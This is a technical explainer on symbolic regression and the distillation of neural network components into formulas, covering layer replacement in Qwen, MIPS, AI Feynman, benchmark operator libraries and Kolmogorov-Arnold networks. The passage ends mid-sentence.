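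The search by Tan and colleagues could not have found a cycle of length ten, because that would need $\sin(0.628x_0)$ and the limit on the sine's input allowed only $\sin x_0$, which repeats every 6.28. The helix study avoided this problem because its researchers chose the form of the function and only had to fit it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, 2026) also uses equations for internal vectors, on a larger scale. In language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language, McCoy replaced the entire process that generates a representation with a closed-form equation, and the models' behavior remained largely unchanged.

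### Replacing the layers of a language model

In their last experiment, Tan and colleagues used formulas to make a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, faster. The model has 28 feed-forward layers, each of which turns one vector of 1,536 numbers into another of the same length. Distilling a layer directly would take 1,536 searches with 1,536 variables each, so they compressed the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 32 directions for the inputs and eight for the outputs, so each layer needed eight formulas with up to 32 variables each. They again used SymTorch's default operator library.

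They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the actual next words of a text. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. They also tested a version that compresses the inputs and outputs but still runs the original layer in between, to separate the effect of the compression from that of the formulas. A third version removes the layer. The table shows how much each version raised the perplexity, and the speed and memory gains from the formulas.

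| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Layers removed | Speed gain | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

When only one layer is changed, the formulas reduce performance no more than compression alone does. The compression-only version still computes the layer's original function, so its entire drop in performance comes from discarding information. Eight directions can carry only a small part of what a layer normally adds to a vector of 1,536 numbers. PCA also keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, but a direction with little variation may still matter for predicting the next word. Tan and colleagues list the fixed set of operators as a limitation,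 but a richer library could not have recovered information that the compression had discarded.

The formulas aren't necessarily accurate copies of the layers. Removing the layer worsens the result by only 0.57, and the formulas prevent about a fifth of that damage. Some of this benefit may come from keeping the layer's average output, which the compressed versions do and the version without the layer does not. Replacing each layer with its average output would test this.

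With more layers changed, the formulas do clearly better than compression alone. Close imitation of the compressed layers can't explain this improvement. Perhaps changing some layers gives the others unusual inputs, to which the original layers respond badly and the simpler formulas respond less.

The formulas themselves failed in one layer, the model's second, where compression alone raised the perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982. An exponential, or a reciprocal with a denominator near zero, could cause an error of that size.

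Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven replaced layers offer a competitive trade-off between speed and perplexity among similar models. Their measurements support this only up to four layers. With five, the model runs at about 5,300 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with a perplexity of 14.21, while the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity at about 6,050 tokens per second. The two perplexities are only roughly comparable because the models divide text into tokens differently.

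### Bits and integers in recurrent networks

All of these searches used libraries for continuous quantities. If a network has learned an algorithm for whole numbers or bits, a discrete library may suit it better, and also makes it possible to require an exact match. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Opening the AI black box* for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. Their program, MIPS, turned trained networks into short Python programs.

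MIPS first searched for the smallest network that could learn a task perfectly. It then recorded the network's hidden states, which often formed tight clusters. In a network trained to add two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, enough to encode two bits. In other networks the states lay on a regular grid, and MIPS converted the grid positions to integers. Once every state was labeled with bits or integers, a table could list the next state for each combination of state and input. The last step was to find a formula for the table.

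For bits, the library was always sufficient, because any function of bits can be written with "and", "or" and "not" by listing the input combinations for which the output is 1. MIPS started from this formula and looked for shorter ones. It also tried every way of assigning labels to the clusters, 24 for two bits and 40,320 for three, and kept the one that gave the shortest program. For binary addition, the result was the method taught in school, where one bit holds the current digit of the sum and the other holds the carry. The carry is 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming bits are 1.

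For integers, MIPS used linear regression if the function was linear. Otherwise, it tried every formula of up to six symbols from a library of ten operations. The four with two inputs were addition, subtraction, multiplication and remainder, and those with one input included adding 1, absolute value and a test for zero. MIPS accepted a formula only if it was exactly right on 100 data points. If none was, it returned the first variable unchanged, so the program still ran but gave wrong answers. PySR would have returned the best approximation it had found, which can be harder to recognize as a failure.

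MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples alone, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Noise was a common cause of MIPS's failures, since a few wrong integers in a table were enough to rule out the correct formula. Another was that some networks stored continuous quantities, for example to track which number had appeared most often, and these had no integer labels to find.

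### A transformer built for extraction

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to discrete states and moved from recurrent networks to transformers. Ordinary transformers mix many quantities in the same vector, so they designed one that stores each quantity as a separate number. Its attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small modules do all the arithmetic. These modules usually have two inputs and one output, which makes them easy to fit with PySR.

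Zhang and colleagues used PySR's default arithmetic library, with extra operators such as ReLU for the nonlinear tasks. They took most of their tasks from the MIPS collection but left out those whose rule these general operators can't express, such as detecting palindromes. Their programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. Because of this selection, the figure measures how often the method finds a formula that the library can represent, not how often a default library is sufficient.

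One of the tasks was parity, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The extracted program simplifies to

$$x + y - 2xy$$

MIPS, with its Boolean library, had returned "$x$ xor $y$" for the same function. On bits, $(x - y)^2$ and $|x - y|$ also give identical values. These formulas would differ on other inputs, but the network only received bits, so no amount of data could distinguish them. The library and the complexity settings determine which one the user sees.

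The formula for parity came from combining a module with the output layer. The module's formula was $3.57(x - 0.41)(y - 0.41) - 0.61$, which is hard to recognize as parity. The output layer multiplies this value by −0.56 and adds 0.17 times each bit. The researchers combined these steps and simplified the result to get the short expression.

Modules can have too few or too many inputs. For the parity of three bits, modules with two inputs failed and modules with three succeeded. Extraction still worked with four inputs, but the error was about 600 times as large as with three, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the larger search space for formulas.

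### Programs for attention heads

For each token, an attention head in an ordinary transformer assigns weights to the tokens in the text, which determine where the head takes information from. A rule such as "look at the previous verb" cannot be expressed naturally with operators like addition and sine. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) therefore replaced the operator library with a programming language. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, a summary of a head's strongest weights on simple stories and asked it to write a Python function that reproduces those weights from the text alone. The function could use standard packages for numerical work and grammatical analysis.

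They scored each program by its overlap with the head's real weights. With $A_{ij}$ for the real weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ for the program's, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

which is 1 for identical weights and 0 for no overlap. Claude then revised the program once, after seeing its best and worst cases.

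Python can express any rule that a computer can carry out, so almost nothing is missing from this library, but the search can only find rules that the language model proposes. The results suggest that its proposals were often poor for the head they were written for. When Hayes and colleagues compared every head with all the programs, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own for 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and nearly all of those in TinyLlama. With the best program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

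The researchers then put the programs into the models, starting with the heads the programs matched best. A program replaces only the weights, so the network still determines what information the head passes on. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

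Removing heads was a stricter control. In TinyLlama, removing up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text and probably contribute little. On multiple-choice questions, removal and replacement gave nearly the same results until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been changed. The programs had a clear advantage only for the heads replaced after that, which they matched less closely.

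## How AI Feynman uses a neural network to break a formula into parts

AI Feynman trains an ordinary network on a table of data and then looks for ways to split the formula into simpler functions, whereas the researchers in the force-law experiments built the split into the network's structure.

### The order of the steps

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, which *Science Advances* published in 2020, have the program try several methods in turn:

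1. **Dimensional analysis.** If the user supplies physical units, the program combines the variables into ratios that have none. Newton's law for two bodies has nine variables: $G$, two masses and six coordinates. Dividing the force by $Gm_1^2/x_1^2$ and using ratios such as $m_2/m_1$ leaves six.
2. **Polynomial fitting.** The program fits polynomials up to the fourth degree, which only requires solving linear equations.
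3. **Enumeration.** It tries every valid string of symbols, shortest first, until one fits or time runs out.
4. **Network tests.** It trains a network and checks for symmetry and separability.
5. **Transformations.** It applies a function such as a square, logarithm or cosine to the outputs, then repeats the polynomial fit and the enumeration.

Whenever a step produces a simpler problem, the whole procedure starts again on that problem.

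The enumeration uses three operator sets in turn:

| Set | Symbols | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | Arithmetic, add 1, subtract 1, change sign, reciprocal, square root, exponential, logarithm, sine, cosine, $\pi$ |
| Second | 7 | Arithmetic, add 1, change sign, 0 |
| Third | 18 | The first set plus absolute value, arcsine, arctangent and 0 |

Udrescu and Tegmark chose this sequence as a compromise between a large library and a small one. The program fits one overall constant automatically but must build any other number from symbols, so $4\pi$ can take seven symbols.

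The transformations work like extra operators that can appear only on the outside of a formula. For example, none of the three sets contains arccosine, but the program still found a relativity formula with an arccosine on the outside by taking the cosine of the outputs and searching for the remaining expression.

### A function that depends on a difference

Suppose the table was generated by

$$y = \frac{x_3}{1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2}$$

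with every input between 1 and 5. With the first operator set, this formula takes ten symbols. The 14 symbols and three variables allow $17^{10}$ strings of that length, about two trillion, although many of them aren't valid formulas.

To test whether $y$ depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ only through their difference, the program adds the same amount to both. One row might have $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2.5$, $x_3 = 2$ and $y = 1.6$. The table almost certainly has no row with $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3.5$ and $x_3 = 2$, but the network gives an output for any inputs. If $y$ does depend only on the difference and the network has learned the function well, that output will also be close to 1.6.

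The program makes this shift in every row and accepts the symmetry if

$$\frac{\text{RMS}\big[\hat f(x_1+1,\,x_2+1,\,x_3) - \hat f(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big]}{\text{RMS}\big[\hat f(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big]} < 7\,\epsilon$$

Here $\hat f$ is the network, RMS is the root mean square over all rows, and $\epsilon$ is the network's relative error on held-out data. This error was between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ for the equations that Udrescu and Tegmark tested. With an error of $10^{-4}$, the outputs may change by up to 0.07%. They chose the factor of 7 because it worked well on their first 100 equations.

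The program has similar tests for sums, products and ratios. To test for a sum, it would raise $x_1$ by 1 and lower $x_2$ by 1. In the row above, this changes the correct output from 1.6 to 0.28, so the test fails.

The published test shifts every row by 1, which in this example moves 44% of the rows outside the network's training range. A network that extrapolates badly could therefore fail the test even if the function has the symmetry.

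Once the test succeeds, the program replaces the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a single column, $u = x_1 - x_2$. The outputs in the table stay the same, so the new problem contains none of the network's errors. The new formula, $x_3/(1+u^2)$, takes six symbols, and there are about 17 million strings of that length.

The program can now test whether the function is a product of a function of $u$ and a function of $x_3$. It holds each variable at its average, here 0 for $u$ and 3 for $x_3$, and checks whether

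$$f(u, x_3) = \frac{f(u, 3)\,f(0, x_3)}{f(0, 3)}$$

The right-hand side is $\frac{3}{1+u^2}\cdot x_3 \cdot \frac{1}{3}$, which equals the left. With a real network the two sides differ slightly, and the program allows a difference of up to ten times the network's error. A similar test checks whether the function is a sum.

The first piece is $f(u,3) = 3/(1+u^2)$. The table rarely has rows where $x_3$ is exactly 3, so the program takes these values from the network and loosens the tolerance for the fit. The reciprocal of this piece is a polynomial, which the program can fit without trying any strings. The program then divides the original outputs by the formula for the first piece, which leaves a multiple of $x_3$.

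Newton's law follows the same path. After dimensional analysis, the program found two differences and a product, and polynomials were enough for both pieces.

### Results against Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark compared AI Feynman with an older program, Eureqa, on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. With up to two hours per equation, AI Feynman found all 100 and Eureqa found 71. On 20 harder equations from other physics books, AI Feynman found 18 and Eureqa found 3. The second result is better evidence because they had tuned AI Feynman on the first 100 equations and fixed its settings before trying the other 20.

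The network played a small part in the perfect score. According to the published list of methods, only seven of the 100 equations needed a network-based step, and dimensional analysis alone solved about a quarter. The network mattered more on the harder equations, where it helped with seven of the 18 successes. The program also used the network more when the researchers turned off dimensional analysis, including six times for Newton's law alone. It solved 93 of the 100 equations in that test.

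Both failures came from pieces too long to find by enumeration. One was a formula for the power of gravitational waves, which dimensional analysis had reduced to a multiple of $a^2(1+a)/b^5$. This is a function of $a$ times a function of $b$, but the fifth power made the outputs vary so widely that the network did not detect the split. Without the split, enumeration would have taken about two years.

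The other failure was a formula from electrostatics. The original operator set could represent it, but Udrescu and Tegmark estimate that enumeration would have taken 100 times the age of the universe to find it. Adding a squaring operator and choosing units that remove a factor of $4\pi$ would have left a formula of only ten symbols, which enumeration could have found quickly.

The method's success also depends on the kind of function. On another collection, made up mostly of arbitrary combinations of elementary functions, AI Feynman found 66.7% of the formulas and Eureqa found 48.9%. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute AI Feynman's lower score here to the absence of the symmetries and splits common in physics.

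### What AI Feynman 2.0 adds

The first version of AI Feynman can combine two variables only by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced these four options with a test based on the network's gradient, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each input.

Take $f = x_3\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. The variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter only through $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which the earlier tests would miss. But the ratio of the two slopes is

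$$\frac{\partial f/\partial x_1}{\partial f/\partial x_2} = \frac{x_1}{x_2}$$

and doesn't contain $x_3$. The same holds for any function of the form $g(h(x_1, x_2), x_3)$, because the slope of $g$ with respect to $h$ cancels. So the program keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed, substitutes values of $x_3$ from other rows, and measures how much the direction of the gradient in $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes. If it hardly changes, the program looks for a formula $h$ whose gradient has that direction.

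The test can show whether $h$ exists before anyone knows its formula, so the program can skip the search when $h$ doesn't exist. Otherwise, the program still has to write the formula with the operators in its library.

The program can break a long formula into parts by repeating the test. For the relativistic sum of four velocities, measured in units of the speed of light, it found that the first two appear only in the combination $(v_1+v_2)/(1+v_1v_2)$. It replaced them with one variable, found the same pattern for that variable and $v_3$, and solved the remaining two-variable problem by enumeration. Version 2.0 solved all 12 new equations chosen for this kind of structure, while the first version solved five.

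The second addition is a Pareto front, whereas the first version accepted the first formula whose error fell below a threshold. The program measures both complexity and error in bits. If a formula uses $n$ different variables and operators a total of $k$ times, its complexity is $k\log_2 n$ bits, plus the bits needed for its numbers. The complexity of $mv^2/2$ is 13.6 bits. The error measure grows roughly with the logarithm of each error, so a few very inaccurate data points have little influence.

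These changes made the program much less sensitive to noise. The table shows the highest noise level at which each version could still find each of the 100 equations.

| Highest noise level tolerated | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 0 |

The operator library still affects which formulas look simple. For the kinetic energy of a fast particle, the Pareto front contained the classical formula, Einstein's formula and, between them, $mc^2(1/\cos(v/c) - 1)$. This third formula approximates Einstein's well at low speeds and takes fewer bits than the correction terms a physicist would write, but its cosine has no physical meaning. In another test, the program selected $\cos(\cos\theta)$ instead of the correct $\cos^2\theta$. After scaling and shifting, the two differ by at most about 0.02, and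 without a squaring operator the correct expression takes five symbols instead of three.

### The operators in the benchmarks

The Feynman equations later became a standard test. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced SRBench, which compared 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 problems. The true formula is known for 130 of these problems, and according to *SysBio-SR* (2026), 116 of those are Feynman equations. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a method solves a problem if its formula differs from the true one only by an added or multiplied constant.

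These tests provide little evidence about how to choose a library. The Feynman equations need only arithmetic, square roots, exponentials, logarithms, sine, cosine, arcsine and tanh. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) point out in *MorphingNet* that SRBench gives every method the operators that its known formulas require. Langdon's online bibliography of genetic programming quotes the list as arithmetic, sine, cosine, arcsine, arccosine, exponential, logarithm, power, maximum and minimum. The list omits tanh, but a method can build tanh from exponentials.

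Some studies choose problems to fit the library instead. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) excluded Feynman equations that needed arcsine or certain powers, or that were too long or too deeply nested for its model, and kept 78. A high solution rate on such a benchmark is evidence that a method can find formulas when someone has supplied a suitable library.

The way a law is written can change the operators it needs. The Feynman collection lists Snell's law of refraction solved for one of the angles, which requires an arcsine. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) writes the law as a ratio of two sines, partly because experiments measure both angles.

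AI Feynman's ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. Matsubara and colleagues list it among the five methods with the highest solution rates on SRBench. They then rebuilt the Feynman problems with realistic values, whereas the original data treat even the speed of light as a variable between 1 and 5. In a second version, which also added irrelevant variables, AI Feynman solved none of the 120 problems. According to the scores reprinted in *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), it accurately fitted only two of the 30 easiest.

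This collapse may have two causes. The published steps include no test of whether an input affects the output, so every irrelevant variable adds a symbol to the enumeration. The realistic values also span many orders of magnitude, and a wide range had already caused the network to miss the split in the gravitational-wave formula.

PySR has since done better than AI Feynman. *ParFam* (2023) names PySR and uDSR as the best performers on the rebuilt problems, and *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024) found PySR well ahead of AI Feynman on a slightly noisy version of the original equations. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) updated SRBench in *Call for Action*. They tested 25 methods, not including AI Feynman, and replaced the Feynman equations with smaller sets of measurements and noisy simulated data. One of the 25, uDSR, still uses the idea of splitting problems into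 parts.

### How much further a library reaches

Decomposition lets AI Feynman find more formulas with the same operators. In the example above, it reduced the search from a ten-symbol string to two polynomials. The program also supplies the operations that join the pieces, so the enumeration doesn't have to find them.

But someone still has to provide the functions inside the pieces. *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) gives a clear example, the heat flow through the wall of a pipe:

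$$\frac{2\pi\kappa L(T_1 - T_2)}{\ln(r_1/r_2)}$$

AI Feynman can replace the two temperatures with their difference and the two radii with their ratio, then separate the radii from the rest. The remaining function of one variable is a logarithm. If the library had no logarithm and no way to build one, AI Feynman would complete every step except this last one.

Pieces with one variable are also where the splitting stops. Udrescu and colleagues report a failure on

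$$\alpha^3 e^{-\alpha}\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha\,(\cos\alpha\,\sin^2\alpha - 1)(\beta - 5)$$

The program separated $\beta$ from $\alpha$ but couldn't split the remaining function of $\alpha$, because the symmetry and separability tests need at least two variables. That function was also too long to find by enumeration. In another case, the program isolated $\tanh\gamma$ but didn't recognize it, because the library lacked tanh and one minute was too short to find the equivalent expression in exponentials. More time or a tanh operator would have solved this problem. Isolating the piece showed which part of the formula the program couldn't identify, which a failed search over the whole formula wouldn't show.

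### Testing a trained component

AI Feynman normally trains a network as a stand-in for a data set. In symbolic distillation, the network already exists, so researchers can apply the same tests directly to one of its components. For the edge models that learned force laws, they could shift both particles by the same amount and check whether the message changes. If it doesn't, they can replace the coordinates with $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ based on that measurement rather than an assumption about physics.

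The tolerance has to be set differently for a component, however. AI Feynman bases it on the error between its network and the data, but a component matches its own recorded outputs exactly, so that error is zero. A tolerance of zero would reject almost every symmetry, because training usually produces only approximate ones. The network's prediction error is a reasonable guide if the goal is to find the law that generated the data. But if the goal is to describe the component, a small departure from symmetry is part of what it computes, and splitting the formula would remove it.

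Other parts of the method carry over less well. The inputs to a hidden layer have no physical units, so dimensional analysis doesn't apply. A shifted input may be one that the rest of the network never produces. Udrescu and colleagues also warn that some of the gradient tests need smooth networks. Their test for sums uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so it can't show whether a function splits into a sum. The simpler shift test doesn't have this problem.

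The turbulence study includes AI Feynman in a framework that first trains a neural network as a turbulence model, using indirect observations. The network is useful there because the data don't include the quantity the formula should predict.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) applies an idea close to AI Feynman's gradient test to single neurons. A neuron in a classifier may compute $g(h(\mathbf{x}))$, where $h$ is a meaningful quantity and $g$ only stretches or bends its scale. Because $g$ can't change the gradient's direction except to reverse it, the method searches for a formula whose gradient points in the same direction as the neuron's. The search uses SymbolicRegression.jl, the engine behind PySR, rather than AI Feynman. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) extends the method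 to the internal coordinates that networks learn.

If a search matches gradient directions, the operator library doesn't need to contain the function on the outside of the formula. For example, if a neuron computes $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ and the library has no square root, an ordinary search can't return the exact function. A gradient search can still return $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which has the same gradient direction everywhere. A missing function inside $h$ would still prevent an exact match, and the operators in the library have to be differentiable.

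## How Kolmogorov-Arnold networks match learned curves to named functions

AI Feynman splits a formula until only functions of one variable remain, and then has to identify them. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is built from such functions from the start. In a standard network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each node adds up its inputs and applies a fixed function such as ReLU. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, called an edge function, and the nodes only add.

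*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) in its current form. PySR and SymTorch can examine networks built for other purposes, whereas the KAN is designed to be turned into a formula after training.

### Curves on the connections

Let $x_i$ be the numbers that enter a layer and $\phi_{j,i}$ the edge function from input $i$ to node $j$. The layer computes

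$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

Stacking layers gives a network whose shape is a list of node counts. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five nodes in the middle and one output, and therefore $2 \times 5 + 5 \times 1 = 15$ edge functions. Each has the form

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} + w_s\sum_m c_m B_m(x)$$

The first term is a fixed curve that resembles a smoothed ReLU, and the second is a spline. Each $B_m$ is a bump that is zero outside a short stretch of the input range, and training adjusts the heights $c_m$, so the sum can follow almost any smooth curve. Researchers can switch to narrower bumps partway through training to make the curves more precise.

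The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It states that any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded region can be written as

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

This is a KAN with two layers. But the theorem allows the curves to be jagged or even fractal, and no library would contain those. Liu and colleagues therefore use more layers when the formula calls for them. In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two KANs on

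$$\exp\Big(\frac{s(x_1, x_2) + s(x_3, x_4)}{2}\Big), \qquad s(a, b) = \sin\big(\pi(a^2+b^2)\big)$$

The three-layer network learned smooth curves, as expected, because the formula has squares inside sines inside an exponential, while the two-layer network learned some rapidly oscillating curves. Each layer adds only one level of nesting, so whether a KAN can represent a formula depends on the network's shape as well as on the operator library.

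The nodes in this kind of KAN can't multiply, so the network has to build a product from sums and curves. A KAN that Liu and colleagues trained on $xy$ used the identity $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$, and another, trained on $x/y$ for positive inputs, used $\exp(\log x - \log y)$. A user who expects a product therefore needs a square, or a logarithm and an exponential, in the library, rather than the multiplication operator they would include in PySR.

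### Fitting a named function to each curve

The paper's main worked example is the target $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$. Training starts with a [2, 5, 1] KAN and a penalty that favors a few active curves over many weak ones. Afterwards, the program removes every middle node whose strongest incoming or outgoing curve is close to zero. That leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves, which look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

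Auto-symbolic fitting then replaces the curves with functions from a library. For each curve, the program records the inputs and outputs on sample data. It takes every function $f$ in the library and looks for the constants that bring

$$a\,f(bx + c) + d$$

closest to the recorded outputs. It sweeps $b$ and $c$ over a grid, by default from −10 to 10, and finds $a$ and $d$ by linear regression. The function with the highest $R^2$ replaces the curve. Once all the curves have names, further training adjusts the constants, with the functions themselves fixed.

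The default library in pykan, the program that Liu and colleagues released, has about two dozen entries. A list in one of its tutorials includes these:

| Type | Functions |
|---|---|
| Powers and roots | $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$, $x^4$, $\sqrt{x}$ |
| Reciprocals | $1/x$, $1/x^2$, $1/x^3$, $1/x^4$, $1/\sqrt{x}$ |
| Exponential family | exponential, logarithm, hyperbolic cosine (cosh), Gaussian |
| Trigonometric | sine, tangent, arcsine, arctangent |
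| S-shaped and related | tanh, sigmoid, inverse tanh |
| Other | absolute value, sign, zero |

The library is a list of complete functions, which makes it closer to SINDy's terms than to PySR's operators. Unlike SINDy's terms, each function has adjustable constants, so a sine can be shifted to match a cosine.

Fitting the curves one by one keeps the search small. With 24 functions and three curves, the program makes 72 comparisons instead of testing all $24^3 = 13{,}824$ combinations. But it never compares whole formulas, so its choices are less stable than those of methods that test each function inside the complete network.

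Users can also choose a function by hand. One command ranks the library functions for a single curve, and another fixes the curve to a function that the user names. In pykan's documentation, *kan package*, sine ranks first for the sine curve in this example, with an $R^2$ of 0.9994, followed by the Gaussian at 0.920 and tanh at 0.861. If the user picks a function that fits poorly, the program accepts it but prints a warning.

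Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical user, Alice, who recognizes all three curves from a plot and sets each one to its named function by hand. Further training reduces the loss to machine precision, and the program prints $1.0e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

The automatic mode did worse on the same target. The documentation shows one run with the default library and one with a library of only three functions:

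| Correct function | Default library | Sine, square and exponential only |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | sine (0.9995) | sine (0.9994) |
| Square | cosh (0.9978) | square (0.9963) |
| Exponential | arctangent (0.9997) | exponential (0.9980) |

The numbers in parentheses are $R^2$. The default library contained all three correct functions, but the program chose two wrong ones because they fitted the learned curves slightly better. The result, an arctangent of a sine plus a hyperbolic cosine, is hard to recognize as the original formula. The second run succeeded because someone who knew the answer had removed the competing functions.

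### Why so many functions fit the same curve

A learned curve only covers the range of inputs that the training data produced, and over a short range different functions can look alike. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the parabola $1 - x^2/2$ stays within 0.003 of $\cos x$. At $x = 3$, the parabola equals −3.5 and the cosine equals −0.99.

When the constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are free, the parabola matches the cosine even more closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.99997 for the best fit on this range. Even on the range from −1 to 1, the best parabola reaches 0.9995, about the same as the correct sine in the table above. The errors of an ordinary training run are therefore large enough to hide the difference. Over a full cycle, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the best parabola reaches only 0.92, so the two are easy to tell apart.

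The same thing happens with many other pairs. A small $b$ stretches a function horizontally, so the data cover only a short piece of it, and $c$ determines which piece. A short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, or nearly a parabola around a peak or trough. Cosine, cosh and the Gaussian can therefore all approximate a parabola as closely as the grid for $b$ allows.

The comparison also favors more flexible functions. Multiplying out $a(bx+c)^2+d$ gives a quadratic with three coefficients, so one of the four constants is redundant. The exponential also has a redundant constant, because shifting its input only rescales its output. Cosh and the arctangent use all four. In both documented errors, the chosen function had one more independent constant than the correct one. Since cosh can come arbitrarily close to a parabola, a slight training error in the curve is enough to make cosh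 fit better.

One remedy is to subtract a complexity penalty from each function's score, scaled by an adjustable simplicity weight. Cosh beat the square by only about 0.0015 in $R^2$, so a small penalty would have reversed the result. But if the curve had been a cosine over a short range, the same penalty could have selected the parabola. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* sets this weight to zero in its experiments for such reasons. People assign the complexity values by hand, which can decide a near-tie in favor of a simpler but wrong function.

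The creators of KANs ran into a near-tie of their own in a follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024). They trained a KAN to learn a Lagrangian, a function of position and velocity from which one can derive an object's motion. For a pendulum, the cosine in the potential energy and the square in the kinetic energy came out on top. For a particle moving close to the speed of light, they expected the velocity to enter through

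$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2}} - 1$$

where $v$ is a fraction of the speed of light. No single library function has this shape, so the first search failed. The researchers then fitted the curve with a second KAN that had two curves in a row, and fixed the first as a square. For the second curve, $1/\sqrt{x}$ was among the top five candidates, but $\sqrt{x}$ fitted slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart at moderate speeds. At half the speed of light, $1/\sqrt{1-v^2} - 1$ is 0.155 and $1 - \sqrt{1-v^2}$ is 0.134, even before any rescaling.

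They chose $1/\sqrt{x}$ over the better-fitting square root because kinetic energy should grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light. This reasoning may not hold, because the network learned a Lagrangian, and the textbook Lagrangian of a relativistic particle contains $\sqrt{1-v^2}$, which doesn't grow without limit. Their choice is correct only if they generated the data from a Lagrangian containing $1/\sqrt{1-v^2}$. If they used ordinary relativistic motion, the square root was right.

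### Formulas for knots

Liu and colleagues also tried KANs on a problem from knot theory, where mathematicians describe knots by quantities that don't change when someone deforms the knot. One of these is a whole number, the signature. In 2021, a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind used a neural network to find out which other quantities the signature depends on, and mathematicians then worked out a formula. It uses the longitudinal translation $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$, all of which come from the geometry of the space around the knot:

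$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}$$

A KAN with about 200 parameters predicted the signature from 17 quantities with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for DeepMind's network of about 300,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues report that another group soon reached 80% with a standard network of only 60 parameters, so the small size was not special to KANs.

To get formulas, they trained new KANs on the three important quantities and applied auto-symbolic fitting.

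| Source of the formula | What people decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | The whole formula | 83.1% |
| [3, 1] KAN | The shape | 62.6% |
| [3, 1, 1] KAN | The shape | 71.9% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN | The shape | 84.0% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN, refitted | That the answer is a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Two [3, 1] KANs | That the answer is one KAN divided by another | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula is also the least readable. It combines a sine, a tangent, an arctangent, a cube and several Gaussians, some nested inside others. Yet its values closely match those of the mathematicians' formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Because the KAN could combine terms only by adding them, and the library contained only curves, a simple fraction became a page-wide expression.

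When the researchers assumed a ratio of polynomials, they got a formula that simplifies to

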